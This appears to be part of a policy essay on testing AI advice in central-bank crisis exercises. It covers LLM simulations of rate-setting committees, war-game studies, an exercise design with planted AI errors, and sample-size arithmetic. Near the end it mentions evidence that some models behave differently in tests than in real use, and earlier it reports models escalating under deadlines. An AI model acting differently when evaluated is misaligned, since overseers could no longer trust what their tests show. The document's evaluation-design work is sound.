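Hindsight is a worry because GPT-4o could recall the outcome of 97 percent of the meetings when asked. But the average error was similar for the 22 meetings after its training data ended, and nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcomes it remembered. Forecasts made in advance have been less encouraging so far. An earlier version of the system predicted a cut in April 2026 and a rise in June, but the Federal Reserve left the rate unchanged both times. The final version gets both decisions right, but it was tested on them after they were made.

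The simulation did worst in an emergency. On 15 March 2020, the Federal Reserve cut its rate by a full percentage point to almost zero, while the simulated committee cut it by about a third of a point. In October 2008, the simulated committee cut the rate by a full point, while the Federal Reserve cut it by half a point. Organisers therefore could not correct the results by assuming that AI officials always change rates too little.

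Discussion between the simulated members did not make their decisions more accurate. When Kazinnik and Sinclair skipped the meeting and combined the private recommendations mechanically, the average error was 8.0 basis points, slightly lower than with the meeting. But removing the discussion of the economy, or the chair's opening remarks, raised dissent by about 40 percent. If a real committee works the same way, growing agreement around an AI estimate is poor evidence that the estimate is right. This is a guess, because real members may each know things the others don't, while the simulated ones mostly worked from the same data.

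The choice of members strongly affected the interest rate. In a hypothetical case of rising unemployment and high inflation, Kazinnik and Sinclair gave four of the 12 seats on one committee to former officials who had favoured high rates, and four on another to former officials who had favoured low rates. After four meetings, the two committees' rates differed by 168 basis points. In a crisis exercise, how organisers describe an AI finance minister could likewise determine whether the government supports a rescue.

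The simulation shows that AI can play officials plausibly in routine decisions, but it is weak evidence about how AI would play a governor during a bank run. Officials ordinarily set interest rates at scheduled meetings, where they choose one number, usually close to the last one, and they can change it at the next meeting. An emergency loan may involve a bank that nobody was watching, and the central bank can't take the money back once depositors have the cash.

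### What war games add

War games resemble a crisis more closely, and researchers have used them to compare AI with human experts. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, who played in teams. They then had language models simulate the teams' responses. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they chose noticeably different individual actions and could be more aggressive.

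The models also imitated teams badly, producing shallow and unrealistically harmonious discussions. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which seems to conflict with the large effect of membership in the interest-rate simulation. One possible reason is that Kazinnik and Sinclair described real people in detail, including their careers and speeches, while the war game used brief character traits. The models and tasks also differed, so organisers should check whether changing a character's description changes what the AI player does.

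Later studies found that AI behaviour depends heavily on the model and the setting. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), by Jensen and colleagues, compared seven models and found large differences in how readily they recommended escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three newer models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. None chose to give way to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline. Payne had no human teams for comparison, and a nuclear crisis differs from a bank run. Still, an AI player that behaves well in an untimed trial might act quite differently with a 6 p.m. deadline, so organisers should test it under the deadline the exercise will use.

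### An exercise with planted errors

To measure how officials use AI advice, a central bank has to know when the advice is wrong. In an exercise it can arrange this by planting an error. Several committees work on the regional bank's request in separate rooms. All have the same file and the same lending threshold of 50 percent. Only the advice differs:

| Group | AI advice | What the group's mistakes measure |
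|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 36%, using the crisis false alarm rate | How often committees reject good advice |
| Planted error | 69%, with a note wrongly stating that the false alarm rate comes from past crises | How often committees follow bad advice |
| No AI | None | How often committees get it wrong alone |

Committees that use the AI system also receive its test report, which shows where its false alarm rate comes from. A member who opens the report can find the planted error in a few minutes. The error has to be findable, because missing one that nobody could have found would only be bad luck.

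The afternoon might go like this:

| Time | Inject | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | The regional bank asks for $20 billion by 6 p.m. | All committees |
| 2:20 p.m. | The bank's last examination report | The supervisor |
| 2:45 p.m. | A journalist asks whether a bank is in trouble | The finance ministry |
| 3:10 p.m. | The AI system's estimate | Committees with AI |
| 3:50 p.m. | The governor wants a provisional decision, with reasons | All committees |
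| 4:00 p.m. | The AI system fails and stays down | Committees with AI |
| 4:15 p.m. | Most of the withdrawals turn out to be one company's tax payment | All committees |
| 6:00 p.m. | The deadline | All committees |

Each room needs its own supervisor, finance ministry and bank to call. AI players could play these roles cheaply, as long as the control team sets the facts they give out.

The committees make their provisional decisions before the system fails, which separates the effect of the planted error from the effect of losing the system. The tax payment then forces every committee to revise its estimate by hand. If the committees that had been using AI take 90 minutes and those without it take 30, the extra hour is a measure of how much the central bank depends on the system.

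So far the correct decision is always to lend, so a committee that refuses every loan would look as if it had followed the error. A second case, on another day, should therefore involve an insolvent bank, with a planted error that makes it look solvent. Organisers could also test for omission errors by leaving one vulnerable bank off the system's list of banks to watch.

The central bank should record the following for each committee:

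- **Following the error.** Suppose 60 percent of decisions are wrong with the planted error and 30 percent without AI. The bad advice then accounts for about 30 points, not 60.
- **Rejecting sound advice.** If 15 percent of decisions are wrong with sound advice, the advice has prevented half of the mistakes that committees make alone.
- **Time to decision.** At the regional bank's assumed cost of delay, a committee that takes half an hour longer has spent $500 million.
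- **Quality of the reasons.** Two reviewers score the written reasons without knowing which group the committee was in. They look for facts from the file and for evidence that would have changed the decision.

The first two results together show whether the advice is worth having. With these figures, bad advice raises the committee's error rate by 30 points and good advice lowers it by 15. If the real system is wrong about one bank in five, advice adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 points and removes 0.8 × 15 = 12, so the committee does better with it. The two effects balance when the system is wrong about one bank in three, and above that rate the committee does worse with the advice. A central bank could compare this threshold with the system's error rate in its crisis tests.

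If organisers announce a planted error, everyone will look for it, and the exercise will understate how often officials follow bad advice. But participants who are told nothing may feel tricked and distrust both the organisers and the real system. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone beforehand that any source in the exercise may be mistaken, as in a real crisis, and to reveal the error in the review that evening. The planted estimate should come from a separate copy of the system, marked as an exercise, so that nobody mistakes it for real advice.

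### How many decisions it takes

One exercise can teach the people who take part, but it cannot measure these rates. To tell a true error rate *p*₁ from another rate *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent decisions. The figure 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the statistical power) with a 5 percent risk of a false finding if there is none. For rates of 30 and 60 percent,

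*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.09 ≈ 39,

or about 40 decisions per group. For 30 and 45 percent, each group would need about 160.

Suppose a central bank runs an exercise with six committees, two in each group, and every committee decides on both banks, giving four decisions per group. These decisions aren't fully independent, because a committee that misses one error is more likely to miss the next. If the correlation between a committee's two decisions is 0.3, four decisions provide about as much information as three independent ones. Reaching the equivalent of 40 independent decisions per group would then take 13 such exercises. If both committees in a group followed the error on the first bank, the true rate of following it could still be as low as 22 percent.

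Authorities would therefore need to pool their results, using the same cases, errors and scoring in every country. The World Bank or Toronto Centre could organise this, since both run exercises in many places. However, the World Bank took about 12 years to run its first 39 exercises. At that pace, 13 exercises would take about four years, and central banks would have replaced their AI systems by then. Participants would also have to keep the cases secret from officials who had not taken part.

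A cheaper option is to give hundreds of supervisors and analysts one loan case each, on screen, with an hour to decide. This would quickly produce enough decisions but would leave out the committee. The central bank could use the short cases to estimate the rates and the full exercises to see how group discussion changes them.

### What rehearsals cannot show

Nobody loses money in a crisis simulation, and the governor knows that the regional bank's depositors are fictional, that a mistaken loan will not end a career and that the exercise will finish on schedule. A rehearsal therefore cannot show whether officials who calmly question an AI estimate during the exercise are more likely to rely on it too heavily when they are frightened, or to refuse to use it because they would have to defend it in parliament.

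Political pressure is also hard to reproduce. An actor can play a finance minister who wants the bank saved, but the governor won't have to work with the actor for years afterwards. Participants also know when the crisis is coming because the exercise is scheduled, whereas the Federal Reserve's Board had no such notice of the run on Silicon Valley Bank. An unannounced exercise would be more realistic, but senior officials rarely agree to one.

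The AI system may behave differently in a simulation too. Breeden points to evidence that some models act differently in tests than in real use. A system that detects that a bank is invented might be more or less careful than usual. Staff can make the case as realistic as possible, but they can't be sure that the system has treated it as real.

An exercise also cannot show whether the advice is accurate, because the people who write the exercise decide which answers count as right. A central bank can learn more about how its officials behave from records of real loans. If it scores the written reasons for each emergency loan the same way it scores those from its exercises, it can find out over the years whether officials question the AI system as carefully in a crisis as they did in rehearsal.
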